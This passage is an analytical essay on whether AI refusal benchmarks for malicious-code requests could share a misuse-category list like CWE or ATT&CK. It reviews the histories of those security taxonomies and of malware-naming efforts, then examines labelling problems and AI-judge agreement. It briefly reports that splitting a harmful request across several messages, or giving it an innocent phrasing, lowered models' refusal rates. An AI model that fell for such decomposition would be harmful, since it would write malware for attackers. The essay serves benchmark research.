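The damage would be greater for a list of categories. Researchers can match two organisations' different numbers for the same vulnerability because both refer to one flaw in one product. But if the organisations define spyware differently, there may be no correct match, and researchers would again face the problem that Young and Moody had with the thirteen benchmarks.

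Control over content can be separated from control over money, though much of this debate treats them as one issue. In April 2025 CWE was at risk of losing its funding even though it had a board with formal votes, while ATT&CK had no such board and was not among the programmes MITRE named as in danger. Giving outsiders more votes would not have renewed the contract. A second funder, or a public contract with a longer notice period, would have done more to protect CWE, and neither would have required MITRE's editors to give up their final say.

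Voting does more for legitimacy, particularly when some users stand to gain from a decision. AI developers would have such an interest in a list of misuse categories, because splitting or merging categories can change a model's average refusal rate, as the spyware example showed. A developer might favour whichever division made its models look safer. CWE's limit of one vote per organisation would stop a large developer from outvoting everyone else by filling a board with its employees. It would not stop several developers with the same interest from voting together, or protect the list if they were also its main funders.

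## Why CWE and ATT&CK were adopted when shared malware names were not

CWE and ATT&CK spread because their labels helped people with work they already had to do, such as choosing a code scanner or describing a break-in. Antivirus companies, however, still give the same malware different names, even though antivirus researchers drew up a naming convention in 1991 and MITRE later ran two projects to standardise how people identify and describe malware.

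### Buyers who wanted to compare code scanners

In 2007, a company buying a code-checking tool could not easily find out what each product looked for. The US National Security Agency had studied such tools and found that none was best at everything, so organisations had to use several. Mike Kass of NIST told Government Computer News that the tools overlapped little in the CWE entries they claimed to catch, which left buyers unsure how useful the tools were. MITRE's *Industry News Coverage* (2007) summarises the article.

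CWE made it possible to measure how the tools differed. MITRE examined tools from more than 20 firms and found that they looked for only 45% of the roughly 600 entries then in the list. Sean Barnum of Cigital, a software security company, said the researchers had expected the tools to look for the same kinds of flaw but found them very different. MITRE did not publish results for named products, which probably made it easier for their makers to cooperate.

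Some toolmakers saw a commercial advantage in CWE. Veracode, which tests other companies' software, was the first organisation to declare its service compatible with CWE. It declared which entries it checks for, that its results use CWE numbers, and that users can search by those numbers. In June 2007 Veracode launched a rating service that scored software using CWE and a public severity scale. Customers could rate programs they had bought as well as their own, and scores that used a public list were easier to defend than scores based on Veracode's own categories.

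More than 50 vendors were taking part in CWE by March 2007, eighteen months before version 1.0. This figure covers any kind of participation, so it doesn't show how many products displayed CWE numbers.

### The Top 25

CWE was too long for many of its potential users. In October 2008, a month after version 1.0 came out, the SANS Institute proposed a list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. SANS trains security staff and had been publishing popular "top" lists since 2001. MITRE's *Process*, an account of how the list came about, admits that CWE, with more than 700 entries, could be daunting.

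MITRE invited 29 people from 24 organisations to help. On 25 November it sent them a draft with 25 entries and another 17 to discuss, and two more drafts followed in December. About half of the group commented on the first draft and slightly more than half on the second, mostly people who had not responded before. By 23 December the group had grown to 41 people from 35 organisations, and MITRE and SANS planned to publish the list on 12 January 2009.

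The Top 25 took about three months to produce, while the first official version of CWE took about three years. The Top 25 was quicker because its contributors only had to choose among existing entries. They could disagree about which weaknesses were most dangerous without debating the definitions again.

MITRE now uses CVE data to rank the weaknesses in its Top 25, so the labels on individual records affect a widely seen list. As the 2025 figures showed, issuers have been using fewer discouraged entries. But according to MITRE (2025), the share of Top 25 labels using entries that MITRE allows only with review rose from 7.5% to 15.4%. The share using fully allowed entries fell from 82% to about 79%. These shares also depend on which weaknesses make the Top 25 each year, so they are only a rough guide to how well issuers label.

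### CWE labels in vulnerability records

*The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (Help Net Security, 2026), an interview with CWE lead Alec Summers, describes CWE in its introduction as better known than used for most of its history. Summers replied that organisations had long relied on CWE through code-checking tools, guidance for programmers and internal training. Much of this work concerns private software whose flaws never get a CVE record, so counts of labelled CVE records miss part of CWE's use.

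Summers said that CWE has become part of how companies disclose vulnerabilities. The NVD was already adding CWE labels to records on a large scale by 2019, but now the organisations that issue the records supply most of the labels. Summers argued that security teams facing a growing number of vulnerabilities need to know the causes so that they can set priorities and stop the same mistake from recurring.

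This benefit goes mainly to people who read the records, but the issuer does the labelling. NIST, which runs the NVD, gives issuers a reason to label well by publishing how often their CWE choices match its own. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gives the security company VulnCheck a score of 59.5, in the lowest of three bands. For one vulnerability, VulnCheck chose cross-site scripting and NIST chose SQL injection. For another, the two labels were CWE-1282 and CWE-1284, so the mismatch may be a typing error.

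The score measures agreement with NIST, whose analysts can also be wrong, and one issuer may not be typical. Still, it suggests that organisations can adopt a list long before they apply it consistently.

### Defenders who wanted to describe attacks

ATT&CK helps people detect and investigate break-ins. If a threat report labels an intruder's actions with ATT&CK techniques, a defender can look up each technique and check whether their own systems would detect it. A report that gives only the malware's name is less helpful, because the intruder may use a different program next time.

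Security vendors had a reason to use the same labels. VMRay, which sells software for analysing malware, mapped its existing indicators to ATT&CK in version 3.1 of its main product. It could keep those indicators, and its reports could now use the same terms as other companies' products. VMRay said many security vendors had done similar work. Each new product that uses ATT&CK labels makes them more useful to the others, which helps a list that already has many users.

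It also costs little to start using ATT&CK, because the content is free and software can read it directly.

MITRE's product evaluations put further commercial pressure on vendors to use ATT&CK. Since 2018, MITRE has tested security products by imitating known attacker groups and has published which techniques each product detected. Vendors that want to advertise a good result have to describe it in ATT&CK's terms. How much the evaluations contributed to adoption is unclear, since customers may already have wanted ATT&CK labels.

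The best count of ATT&CK's use covers academic research. Jiang and colleagues found 417 papers that used ATT&CK in some depth. They selected 396 of these from 1,168 different papers found by searching three digital libraries on 31 May 2024, and found the other 21 by following citations. Two security experts screened the search results, and two other researchers checked the selection. Threat intelligence was the most common subject. Threat hunting, the search for intruders that existing defences have missed, was second with 73 papers.

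This was a literature review, so it doesn't show how many companies use ATT&CK or why. Jiang and colleagues searched specifically for papers about ATT&CK, so their total doesn't show what share of all security research those papers make up. They also cite an earlier review that found a gap between academic and industrial use, with industry concentrating on practical tools and researchers on theoretical models.

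### CARO's rules for naming malware

Antivirus companies were giving the same virus different names long before CWE or ATT&CK existed. One user ran several scanners, which reported Kampana, Telefonica, Telecom, Antitel and Spanish on her computer. These were five names for the same virus, so when she removed one, the other scanners stopped reporting the rest. She concluded that the remaining viruses had gone into hiding.

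Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, told this story in a 2005 paper on the naming scheme he helped design. In 1991 the Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization (CARO) formed a committee of three, Bontchev, Friðrik Skúlason and Alan Solomon, to reduce the confusion over malware names. They decided to group malware with similar code into families and give each variant in a family its own name. In "Win32/MyDoom.BQ", for example, Win32 is the platform, MyDoom the family and BQ the variant.

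These rules specified how to build a name but not which name a particular program should have. Two scanners could call the same virus MyDoom.BQ and MyDoom.ED, and both names would follow the rules. At first the committee members met at conferences and chose a name for every known virus, but they could keep this up only until there were about 10,000. By 2005 Bontchev put the total at close to 250,000, and in many months more than 5,000 new programs appeared.

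Bontchev gave several reasons why companies did not sort out the names on their own:

- They had to release protection quickly, and the staff who added it often lacked the expertise to identify the right family.
- Once a name had appeared in press releases and documentation, it was expensive to change.
- An authoritative collection of samples would have needed a large, independent team, but antivirus companies already employed nearly everyone with the skills. Companies with access to the collection would also have had an advantage over their competitors.
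- CARO had no power to enforce its rules. Bontchev called it "just a group of friends", many of whom could not even choose the names their own employers used.

CARO partly succeeded. Bontchev described its naming scheme as the most widely used in antivirus products, although no product followed it fully. The companies had largely accepted a format for names without agreeing on the names themselves. Refusal benchmarks could end up in a similar position if they shared a list of categories but had no common rules for assigning prompts to them.

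CARO's set of ten malware types, which includes viruses, trojans, password stealers and backdoors, is the part of its scheme that most resembles a list of misuse categories. Bontchev doubted that some of these types could be defined precisely. For example, a trojan intentionally does damage without properly warning the user, and he asked whether a program that gave its warning in Swahili would count as one.

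CARO left out worms because researchers used at least three incompatible definitions of the word. It also left out spyware, adware and phishing, either because the definitions were too vague or because antivirus products had too little need for them. All four are categories in RMCBench.

CARO had a rule for programs that fitted several types. It ranked the types by severity, and a program received the most severe one that applied. A program that copied itself and also installed other malware was therefore labelled a virus. Such a rule gives every program one label, but people have to agree on the ranking first, and the label hides the program's other functions.

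### Common Malware Enumeration

MITRE first tried to help with malware names by running the Common Malware Enumeration (CME), which copied CVE. In late 2004, representatives of the US Department of Homeland Security, Symantec, Microsoft, McAfee and Trend Micro signed a letter announcing it. According to Virus Bulletin's *Synchronized malware identification for the new year* (2004), the government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, was to coordinate the project.

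*The Common Malware Enumeration (CME) initiative* (2005), by Jimmy Kuo of McAfee and Desiree Beck of MITRE, explained that CME would give each major outbreak a number that every product could display next to its own name for the malware. If one scanner reported "NewOutbreak.A!M-555" and another "OldFamily.CC!M-555", the user would see from the shared number, M-555, that both had found the same thing.

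Each number covered everything involved in one outbreak. Nimda, for example, spread through emails, web pages and a flaw in web server software, and antivirus companies would normally have named each malicious file separately. After issuing a number, the system stopped issuing more automatically for two hours so that participants could decide whether further submissions were part of the same outbreak.

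CME had support from the industry it was meant to help. Its preliminary board had members from eleven organisations, including most of the best-known antivirus companies. Kuo and Beck thought the main obstacle to clearing up the names was the companies' unwillingness, and that technical difficulties mattered much less once the first days of an outbreak had passed.

When US-CERT launched CME at a conference in Dublin in October 2005, audience members objected that antivirus products distinguish threats in different ways. Kuo acknowledged that one attack could get two numbers, or two attacks the same number. Bontchev, who was there, called the project "impossible to achieve" because he didn't believe MITRE could keep up with the volume. CME's supporters answered that they would number only the most serious threats. They had assigned 23 numbers by then, according to eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan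 Gets Chilly Reception* (2005).

The restriction kept the work manageable but left most malware without a number. Only organisations approved by MITRE and the CME board could request one, and MITRE excluded spyware and adware. In November 2006, MITRE widened the scope to the most common viruses in circulation, though it expected CME's vendors to submit only a handful.

CME issued its last number two months later. *CME RIP* (Seltzer, 2008) counts 39 in all, so CME had added only about one a month since its launch. MITRE retired CME in 2008.

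MITRE's *Common Malware Enumeration (CME™)* attributes CME's lack of adoption to a shift in late 2006 from huge outbreaks to smaller, targeted attacks, which reduced the public's need for common identifiers. This explanation is convenient for MITRE because it puts the cause outside the project, but it has some independent support. While CME was still running, iTnews' *Security sector rethinks common virus names* reported that the project was struggling because major outbreaks had become much less common.

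Seltzer argued that CME numbers would probably have come too late to help even if the outbreaks had continued. People are most confused in the first hours of an outbreak, when nobody knows how big it will become or which companies' names refer to the same program. By the time MITRE could tell that a number was worthwhile, the crisis was likely to be over. Roel Schouwenberg of the antivirus company Kaspersky told Seltzer that he remembered only two CME numbers. One of them, CME-24, belonged to a worm that the media called by a more memorable name, KamaSutra.

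A good number of organisations were ready to use CME identifiers, so unwillingness doesn't seem to have been the main reason CME failed. It had very few identifiers for them to use. MITRE's *Products and Services Including CME Identifiers* lists 31 organisations that had started using them or were about to. Some may only have mentioned the identifiers on their websites, so the figure doesn't show how often a user saw one.

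### MAEC, a language for describing malware

MITRE moved its work on CME into Malware Attribute Enumeration and Characterization (MAEC), a language for recording what a malicious program does and how it is built, so that software can exchange the results of an analysis. Version 5.0, which MITRE released after a public review in 2017, can describe a malware family, the way a program disguises its code and the detection rules it triggers.

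The products that adopted MAEC included several sandboxes, which run suspicious programs in isolation and record their behaviour. MITRE's *MAEC Supporters* lists Joe Sandbox and Palo Alto Networks' WildFire, among others. Sandboxes produce long technical reports automatically, so their makers had a good reason to use a detailed format.

Most other organisations needed less detail, and STIX, the format that ATT&CK also uses, had enough for them. MITRE helped create STIX and transferred it to OASIS in 2015. MAEC stayed with MITRE, and according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, no formal standards body was working on it.

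The developers of STIX considered using MAEC to describe malware but decided against it. In *STIX 2.1 Malware*, a 2016 message to their mailing list, one developer reported that the community had "shot down" the idea. The developer warned that an outside language changes on its own schedule, so product makers would have to track which versions worked together, and proposed adding more malware analysis to STIX itself.

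This left users with little reason to learn a second language. In *Need to integrate MAEC and STIX into single report* (2018), Kumar, a technology executive at J.P. Morgan Chase, asked how to combine the two. Bret Jordan of Symantec replied that the new malware section of STIX should get him "more than 80-90% of the way". Kumar wanted as little customisation as possible, which made a single standard that covered most of his needs attractive.

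MITRE has since built another list for malware analysts, the Malware Behavior Catalog. It sorts behaviours by objectives adapted from ATT&CK's tactics and adds two objectives for malware that resists analysis. MITRE says that two open-source analysis tools, capa and CAPE, label their results with entries from both the catalogue and ATT&CK. MITRE therefore gave analysts who wanted a shared vocabulary for malware one that extended an already popular list.

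### Antivirus labels still disagree

Malware researchers often use VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, to identify which family each sample belongs to. The products still use different names for the same family, so researchers run tools such as AVClass to reconcile them afterwards.

AVClass breaks each product's label into words, discards generic ones, merges known aliases and derives a family name from what remains. In one of Seltzer's examples from 2008, Panda called a program Bagle.BE and Sophos called it W32/Bagle-AU, so the shared word easily gives the family. Another example is harder because CA called the program Win32.DlWreck, Norman called it W32/Vidlo.P and Symantec called it Download.Trojan. A tool would need a record that DlWreck and Vidlo were aliases, and Symantec's label would not help because its words are generic.

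Labels from tools like AVClass can look more reliable than they are. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 Android malware samples whose families they could establish from published expert reports. They then labelled the samples with AVClass2, a newer version of AVClass, and ClarAVy, a similar tool. For 25.38% of the samples that both tools labelled, the tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts. Both tools start from antivirus products' labels, so they are likely to repeat mistakes that several products share.

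These errors affect later research. Bai and colleagues found that two programs for sorting malware into families were more than 96% accurate when trained on the expert labels, but only about 60% accurate when trained on labels from antivirus products. Antivirus labels also change over time. When researchers rescanned an older Android collection, about 19% of the family labels differed from the originals.

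Expert reports aren't perfect either. Kaspersky called one sample Youzicheng and IBM called it Cookiethief, and their reports described quite different behaviour. Bai and colleagues could not decide which report was right, so they left the sample out. They dropped only four samples for this reason, but that may be because few samples appeared in more than one report.

Broad malware types also cause problems, and these matter more for misuse categories than problems with family names do. Bai and colleagues also sorted their samples by Kaspersky's types, and 530 samples (6.5%) have two types. Their table lists "Trojan-Spy;Backdoor" (154 samples) and "Backdoor;Trojan-Spy" (66 samples) as separate categories.

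Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, checked ten datasets of malicious programs converted into images for image-recognition software. In one dataset, MalNet-Tiny, 7.7% of image pairs with identical visual fingerprints had different labels. The largest groups with conflicting labels involved overlapping types, such as adware and spyware. MalNet-Tiny's labels also come from combined antivirus results.

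Antivirus products can even disagree about whether a program is malicious. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) examined 185 malicious Mac programs with identical structures and found that the products did not detect 143 of them consistently. This problem is separate from naming, but it limits the information any tool can get from the products' output.

Young and Moody's merger of benchmark categories has the same weakness as AVClass, because they worked from labels that other people had assigned.

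### Comparing the five cases

The table compares CWE and ATT&CK with the three attempts to standardise malware names or descriptions.

| | CWE | ATT&CK | CARO | CME | MAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | MITRE | MITRE | Informal group of researchers | MITRE | MITRE |
| US government support | Yes | Unclear | No sign of any | Yes | Yes |
| Stable identifiers | Yes | Mostly | No, companies chose the names | Yes | Does not number malware |
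| What users classify or describe | Types of flaw | Attackers' goals and methods | Individual malware variants | Major outbreaks | Features of malicious programs |
| Main reason to use it | Compare tools and find causes | Compare attacks with defences | Recognise related malware | Match product names during an outbreak | Exchange detailed analyses |
| Result | Widely used | Widely used | Common format, different names | Retired in 2008 | Mostly specialised use |

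MITRE ran four of the five, so a trusted steward was not enough for success. Government support and stable identifiers were not enough either, since CME had both. But CARO's format spread through the industry without an official steward.

A more promising explanation is that CWE and ATT&CK need fewer entries. CWE still has fewer than a thousand weaknesses after twenty years, and Enterprise ATT&CK has even fewer techniques. Most new vulnerabilities and attacks fit an existing entry, so MITRE can take months to consider a new one while users keep using the existing ones. Under CARO's scheme, every new variant needed its own name, and CME needed a new number for each outbreak. A shared list for refusal benchmarks would be more like CWE and ATT&CK in this respect, because benchmark makers would add new prompts far more often than new categories.

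This can't be the whole explanation, because CVE, like CME, gives a number to each new case and still handles tens of thousands a year. CVE's partner organisations share the work, while CME accepted requests from a small group and had to approve each one. Seltzer also noted that vulnerabilities usually become public with a description and often a fix, whereas malware appears unannounced. A CME number was most useful in the first day or two, while a CVE number remains useful as long as anyone runs the affected software.

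Companies also had more reason to use CWE and ATT&CK than CME. Putting CWE or ATT&CK labels in a product helped a company sell it by showing customers what it covered. Displaying a CME number mainly helped customers who also used a competitor's scanner, and an antivirus company had to protect its customers from a virus whether or not anyone agreed on the name. The 31 organisations on MITRE's list show that many were willing to make some effort, but they had little reason to push for more numbers when CME slowed down.

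Vendors could add CWE, ATT&CK and CME labels while keeping their own, so ease of adoption doesn't explain why CME failed and the other two succeeded. It may still have been necessary for their success. CARO's common names would have been harder to adopt, because companies would have had to change names they had already published.

MITRE's *Archive* lists five other projects that MITRE handed to different organisations and five that it retired. Common Event Expression, a standard way of recording events on computers, ended in 2013 when its government sponsor stopped paying for it. CybOX, a language for describing things seen on a network, became part of STIX in 2017. Naming schemes for computer settings and products moved to NIST and were still active in 2018. A list can therefore continue after its first maintainer hands it over, and the end of a project doesn't always mean that users rejected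 the idea.

Even with these additions, there are too few cases to tell which feature mattered most. CWE and ATT&CK also both have a limited number of entries and help vendors sell products, so nobody can tell from their success which of these was more important. Most of what is known about users' motives comes from MITRE and from companies with something to sell, and counts of vendors or research papers don't explain why people adopted a list.

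The timing of the projects also makes them harder to compare. MITRE released ATT&CK to the public about seven years after it retired CME, and by then companies were dealing with different threats and products. CME also lost its main purpose when large outbreaks became rare. If the outbreaks had continued, MITRE might have found a faster way to assign numbers, or CME might have failed anyway for the reasons Seltzer gave.

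## Whether a category can be defined by the misuse a prompt asks for

Makers of refusal benchmarks could copy MITRE's boards, version numbers and release notes and still end up with labels that nobody can rely on. The main objection to a shared list of misuse categories goes like this:

1. An entry in CWE or ATT&CK refers to something an analyst can check, such as a flaw in code or an action during a break-in.
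2. A misuse category refers to a purpose, and the person who writes a prompt may hide that purpose, leave it open or misstate it.
3. Two careful labellers can therefore put the same prompt in different categories, with no further evidence to show who is right.
4. So good governance alone can't keep the categories stable.

This argument would apply however well someone ran the list, so MITRE's record as a steward does not rebut it. The argument's assumptions about ATT&CK and about prompts are easier to question.

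### Purpose in the security lists

CWE fits the objection fairly well. An analyst with access to the code can check whether a program limits the length of its input, whatever the programmer intended. But even a well-understood flaw can fit more than one entry. In 2008, the CWE team knew exactly what a "double unlock" was and still found three defensible entries for it.

ATT&CK depends on purpose far more than the objection implies. MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of a technique, and Elastic describes the 2026 division of Defense Evasion as a split by the attacker's intent. MITRE's design paper gives the example of an attacker deleting files. Doing so to avoid detection is File Deletion, which came under Defense Evasion when the paper was written, while doing so to deprive the victim of the files is Data Destruction, under Impact.

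ATT&CK also separates malware from tools by intention. Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory, counts as a tool because defenders and testers could use it as well.

Other techniques look entirely innocent. Valid Accounts covers attackers who log in with a real user's name and password, which can look just like that user logging in. In *Ambiguous Techniques* (2025), Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense give such cases a name. A technique is ambiguous if what a defender can observe isn't enough to determine intent. They suggest looking for three kinds of context:

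- **Peripheral:** outside intelligence about who is attacking the company or its industry, which helps most before a break-in.
- **Chain-level:** what happened before, after or at the same time.
- **Technique-level:** who acted, with what commands, at what hour and on which part of the network.

Office workers compress files into archives every day, for example, but attackers do it too. In *Context to Determine Intent*, researchers at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense mapped well-known breaches and found that attackers often sent the data out immediately after archiving it. Most of the detection rules they built from such patterns link just two techniques. In a follow-up, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) worked out the minimum data needed to detect a technique and added a confidence score, which seven companies helped to test.

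People who use ATT&CK therefore regularly deal with actions whose purpose is uncertain. Unlike someone labelling a prompt, they can often collect more evidence. They can also record an action without first deciding whether it was malicious. MITRE lets each organisation decide whether to attach technique labels to activity that wasn't part of a real incident.

More evidence won't resolve every dispute, because some of the ambiguity is in the definitions. Meng et al. (2026) point out that when software gives a language model the official ATT&CK definitions to work from, any ambiguity in them carries over into the results.

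### The purpose behind a benchmark prompt

Researchers write or generate a benchmark prompt to represent a kind of misuse, so they can record which kind they meant. When a real user asks a chatbot for a program, the user may be the only one who knows what it is for.

ASTRA did this in the written rationales that come with its prompts. Young and Moody describe many of the prompts as having respectable cover stories, such as a compliance audit or a penetration test (an authorised attack that checks an organisation's security). The rationales are useful because a labeller who saw only the prompt might believe the story.

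ASTRA's rationales are weaker evidence than they seem, though. The same automated pipeline produced each request and its rationale together, so the rationale records what the pipeline was supposed to produce but doesn't confirm that a reader would see that meaning in the request. A model under test never sees the rationale. If a request for an audit script looks legitimate, the rationale may be enough to categorize it, but it doesn't show that a model should have refused.

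A category can depend on what the requested program would do or on the reason the prompt gives for wanting it. A labeller can look for both in the text without having to know anyone's private intention. The two can vary separately. In CIRCLE, the benchmark about using up a computer's resources, each request has an openly malicious phrasing and a plausibly innocent one, but the category stays the same because both phrasings involve the same resource. Young and Moody report that the innocent phrasing substantially weakened refusals, although the models refused little to begin with. Of all the risky requests, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%.

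This deals with much of the objection, but a vague prompt may still support only a broad label, just as some attack reports lack the detail to identify a sub-technique.

### Checks outside the prompt

Some benchmarks have evidence beyond the prompt. RedCode runs an agent's code in an isolated environment and uses scripts to check the outcome, which distinguishes an agent that declined from one that tried and failed. When a prompt asks an agent to write malware, RedCode sends the resulting program to VirusTotal. Antivirus products often disagree about types of malware, so a detection is better evidence that a program is harmful than that it belongs to a particular type, such as spyware.

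Scam2Prompt checks web addresses against three services that track malicious sites, and counts a response as malicious if its code contains a known scam address. Young and Moody consider it the only one of the thirteen benchmarks whose construction relied on an external source of truth. A match shows only that an address is on a list at the time of the check, not which category of misuse the prompt belongs to.

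All of these checks examine the model's answer, but when a model refuses, there is no program to run or address to look up. A category based on outputs would therefore leave out the prompts the model refused, which the refusal rate is supposed to count.

Benchmark makers could work around this problem by having a compliant model answer every prompt once, then labelling each prompt by what the resulting program does. But another model might write a different program for the same prompt, and someone would still have to decide which of a program's functions matter. The makers would also have to produce a collection of working malware just to label their prompts. Young and Moody avoided this by labelling only the requests in their prompt bank.

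### Four hard cases

Suppose an employer asks for a program that records what staff type on company computers. A parent, a stalker or a security tester might send almost the same request. The program's function is clear, but whether it is spyware depends on who owns the computer and whether the people using it have agreed to be recorded. If the category is called "spyware", the labeller has to decide this with very little information. Calling it "records typing" avoids that decision, and the same category could then include lawful requests for testing false refusals.

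Programs with several harmful functions cause a different problem. Some ransomware copies a victim's files before locking them, so a request for it involves both extortion and data theft. Suppose a benchmark has 60 prompts for ransomware alone, 20 for data theft alone and 20 for programs that do both. If a model refuses 54, 10 and 16 respectively, its overall refusal rate is 80%, but its rate for each category depends on how the benchmark categorizes the last 20 prompts.

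| Where the prompts for both functions count | Ransomware | Data theft | Average with equal category weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware only | 87.5% | 50% | 68.8% |
| Data theft only | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Both categories | 87.5% | 65% | 76.3% |

The rule for overlapping prompts changes the average by almost nine points, even though the model's answers stay the same. Any of the three rules could work if every benchmark used the same one, but if each maker chose its own, the averages would differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

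In a third kind of case, a user splits a harmful task into harmless steps. MOCHA contains 3,601 such conversations, and Young and Moody report that spreading a request over several messages lowered one model's refusal rate by as much as 54.1 points. A labeller who read each message separately might find nothing to categorise. The category applies to the whole conversation, just as a defender may need to see what happens after files are archived before calling it theft. But if the model stops cooperating halfway, the program is never finished, and the labeller needs to know what the benchmark's maker had planned.

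The fourth case is Scam2Prompt, whose prompts are ordinary developer requests with no sign of bad intent. The harm occurs when the model writes code containing a scam address, which happened in 12.7% to 43.8% of cases depending on the model. Young and Moody's map puts most of these prompts under phishing, though the user hasn't asked for it. Refusing would be wrong, since a good model would do the task without the scam address.

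Scam2Prompt looks closer to vulnerability evaluation than to refusal evaluation under Young and Moody's own distinction. It tests something important, but it doesn't fit naturally in a list of misuse requests. Putting it under phishing makes that category's refusal rate harder to interpret, because a low rate would be bad for some prompts and good for others.

### One label, several labels or separate axes

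If each prompt gets a single label, every prompt is counted once, but labellers have to ignore some of what they know. Allowing several labels keeps more information but leads to double counting, unless each label counts for only a fraction of a prompt.

A third option is to describe each prompt on separate axes for its stated purpose, the function of the program, and the form of the request, such as whether it asks for code and whether it comes in one message or several.

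| Request | One label | Several labels | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record staff typing for an employer | Spyware, or no category | Spyware and workplace monitoring | Purpose: monitoring staff. Function: records typing. Form: code, one message |
| Copy a victim's files, then lock them for ransom | Ransomware or data theft, depending on the rule | Ransomware and data theft | Purpose: extortion. Function: copies and locks files. Form: code, one message |
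| Build a data-stealing program in small steps | Data theft, if the labeller reads the whole conversation | Data theft and perhaps others | Purpose: not given. Function: copies and sends files. Form: code, several messages |
| Ordinary request that leads to a scam address | Phishing, although nobody asked for it | Phishing and web development | Purpose: ordinary development. Function: harmless as requested. Form: code, one message |

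Separate axes work best for the employer's program and the scam address, because the labeller doesn't have to treat an innocent request as malicious. They don't remove the overlap in the ransomware case, because that program still has two functions. The function axis therefore needs its own rule about multiple labels.

ATT&CK is partly organised by purpose. MITRE treats tactics, which describe an attacker's goals, as tags on techniques, and a sub-technique doesn't have to share all its parent's tags. In 2020, for example, Process Injection was tagged with both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but its sub-technique Process Hollowing was tagged only with Defense Evasion. This let MITRE give a technique several purposes, and vary them among its sub-techniques, while keeping the hierarchy of functions simple.

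Young and Moody already separate a prompt's form from its content. Alongside their 22 malware categories, they describe prompts by how they reach the model, how many turns they take, and whether the request is direct, jailbroken or indirect. They found that no benchmark combines explicit jailbreaks with conversations of several turns, a gap that malware categories alone would not have revealed. Form should be the easiest axis to label because most of it is visible in the prompt, but the review gives the number of benchmarks with single-message requests for code as eleven in one place and ten in another.

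The main drawback of using several axes is small groups. Twenty functions, three kinds of purpose and two forms would make 120 combinations. If the 1,554 code requests in Young and Moody's prompt bank were spread evenly, each combination would have about 13 prompts, and one extra refusal would change its refusal rate by nearly eight percentage points. Researchers would usually have to report results for one axis at a time.

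More axes also require more decisions, which gives labellers more chances to disagree. If two labellers had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of three axes, and each axis were independent of the others, they would agree on all three for only about 73% of prompts. However, they could see which axes they disagreed on. If they instead chose "spyware" and "remote access" from a single list, the labels wouldn't show whether they disagreed about the program's purpose or its function, or just preferred different words.

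### Code or knowledge

Young and Moody's prompt bank provides the best evidence that labellers can agree about malicious prompts, but that evidence covers only the form of the request. They wanted to separate requests for a working program, such as writing a keylogger ("code"), from requests for information, such as explaining how keyloggers work ("knowledge"). The difference matters because an attacker can run a program right away but still has to put an explanation into practice.

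The prompts came from four benchmarks. Duplicates and MalwareBench's jailbroken variants were removed, and CySecBench was filtered for phrases such as "write" or "develop", which left 3,133 prompts. Five AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba labelled each prompt using the same instructions and eight worked examples, and the majority label became the official one.

Young and Moody measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

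κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

All five models gave a valid label on 2,488 prompts, and all five agreed on 2,170 of them. Kappa across the 2,488 was 0.876. The published vote counts imply that any two models agreed about 94% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance.

| Source | Prompts judged | Majority "code" | Majority "knowledge" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
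| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 0 | −0.001 |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 0 | 1.000 |
| CySecBench | 1,820 | 695 | 1,125 | 0.775 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 130 | 390 | 0.942 |
| All | 3,133 | 1,618 | 1,515 | 0.876 |

The kappa scores for RMCBench and MalwareBench are weak evidence of how hard the task is. Nearly every label in RMCBench was "code", so chance agreement was close to 1 and kappa fell to about zero even though the judges hardly ever disagreed. In MalwareBench every judge labelled every prompt "code", which makes kappa zero divided by zero, so the score of 1.000 can only be a convention. CySecBench is the most useful test because it has many prompts of both kinds, and its kappa was the lowest of the meaningful scores.

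The overall figure of 0.876 also leaves out 645 prompts, about a fifth of the total, because at least one judge returned an error or an unusable answer. If this happened more often with awkward prompts, the figure is too high. A smaller problem is that the paper reports at least three matching votes for every prompt but also lists some with a majority of two out of three.

No human labelled the prompts, so the judges might share the same mistakes. Young and Moody cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's ratings of conversational safety had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings. In their review they use this as a warning about AI judges, but in the prompt bank paper they add that the median human annotator's correlation was only 0.51, which makes the result look reassuring. Neither correlation measures how well judges choose between code and knowledge.

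### From two labels to many

The prompt bank also contains 27 malware categories, which Young and Moody copied from the original benchmarks. As a result, it treats "Network Attacks" (138 prompts from CySecBench) and "Network attacks" (75 prompts from RMCBench) as different categories. The judges never assessed the 27 categories, so the kappa of 0.876 doesn't measure how consistently anyone could sort the prompts into them.

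In a pilot they later abandoned, Young and Moody used four labels: code, knowledge, mixed and unclear. The judges agreed less than when they had only two labels, and most of the disagreement was about "mixed". Young and Moody kept only "code" and "knowledge" for this reason and others, including that one-word answers from a short list are easier to process. Dropping "mixed" was sensible for their purposes, but it meant the judges had to label mixed prompts as either code or knowledge.

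A list of 22 malware categories has 231 pairs that could be confused, compared with one in the prompt bank. Some pairs are unlikely to be confused, such as ransomware and hardware attacks, but others overlap. Programs that both spy and give an attacker remote control, for example, are not rare. A high score with two labels is therefore a poor predictor of the score with 22.

A closer comparison is *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models* (Bai, Jelodar and colleagues, 2026). Malware experts sorted 200 Windows programs into ten types, such as trojan, worm, ransomware and spyware, assigning each program exactly one type. They worked from each program's source code and a list of the system functions it used. Before discussion, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. If they used each type about as often as it appears in the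 final labels, they gave the same label to roughly 81% of the programs.

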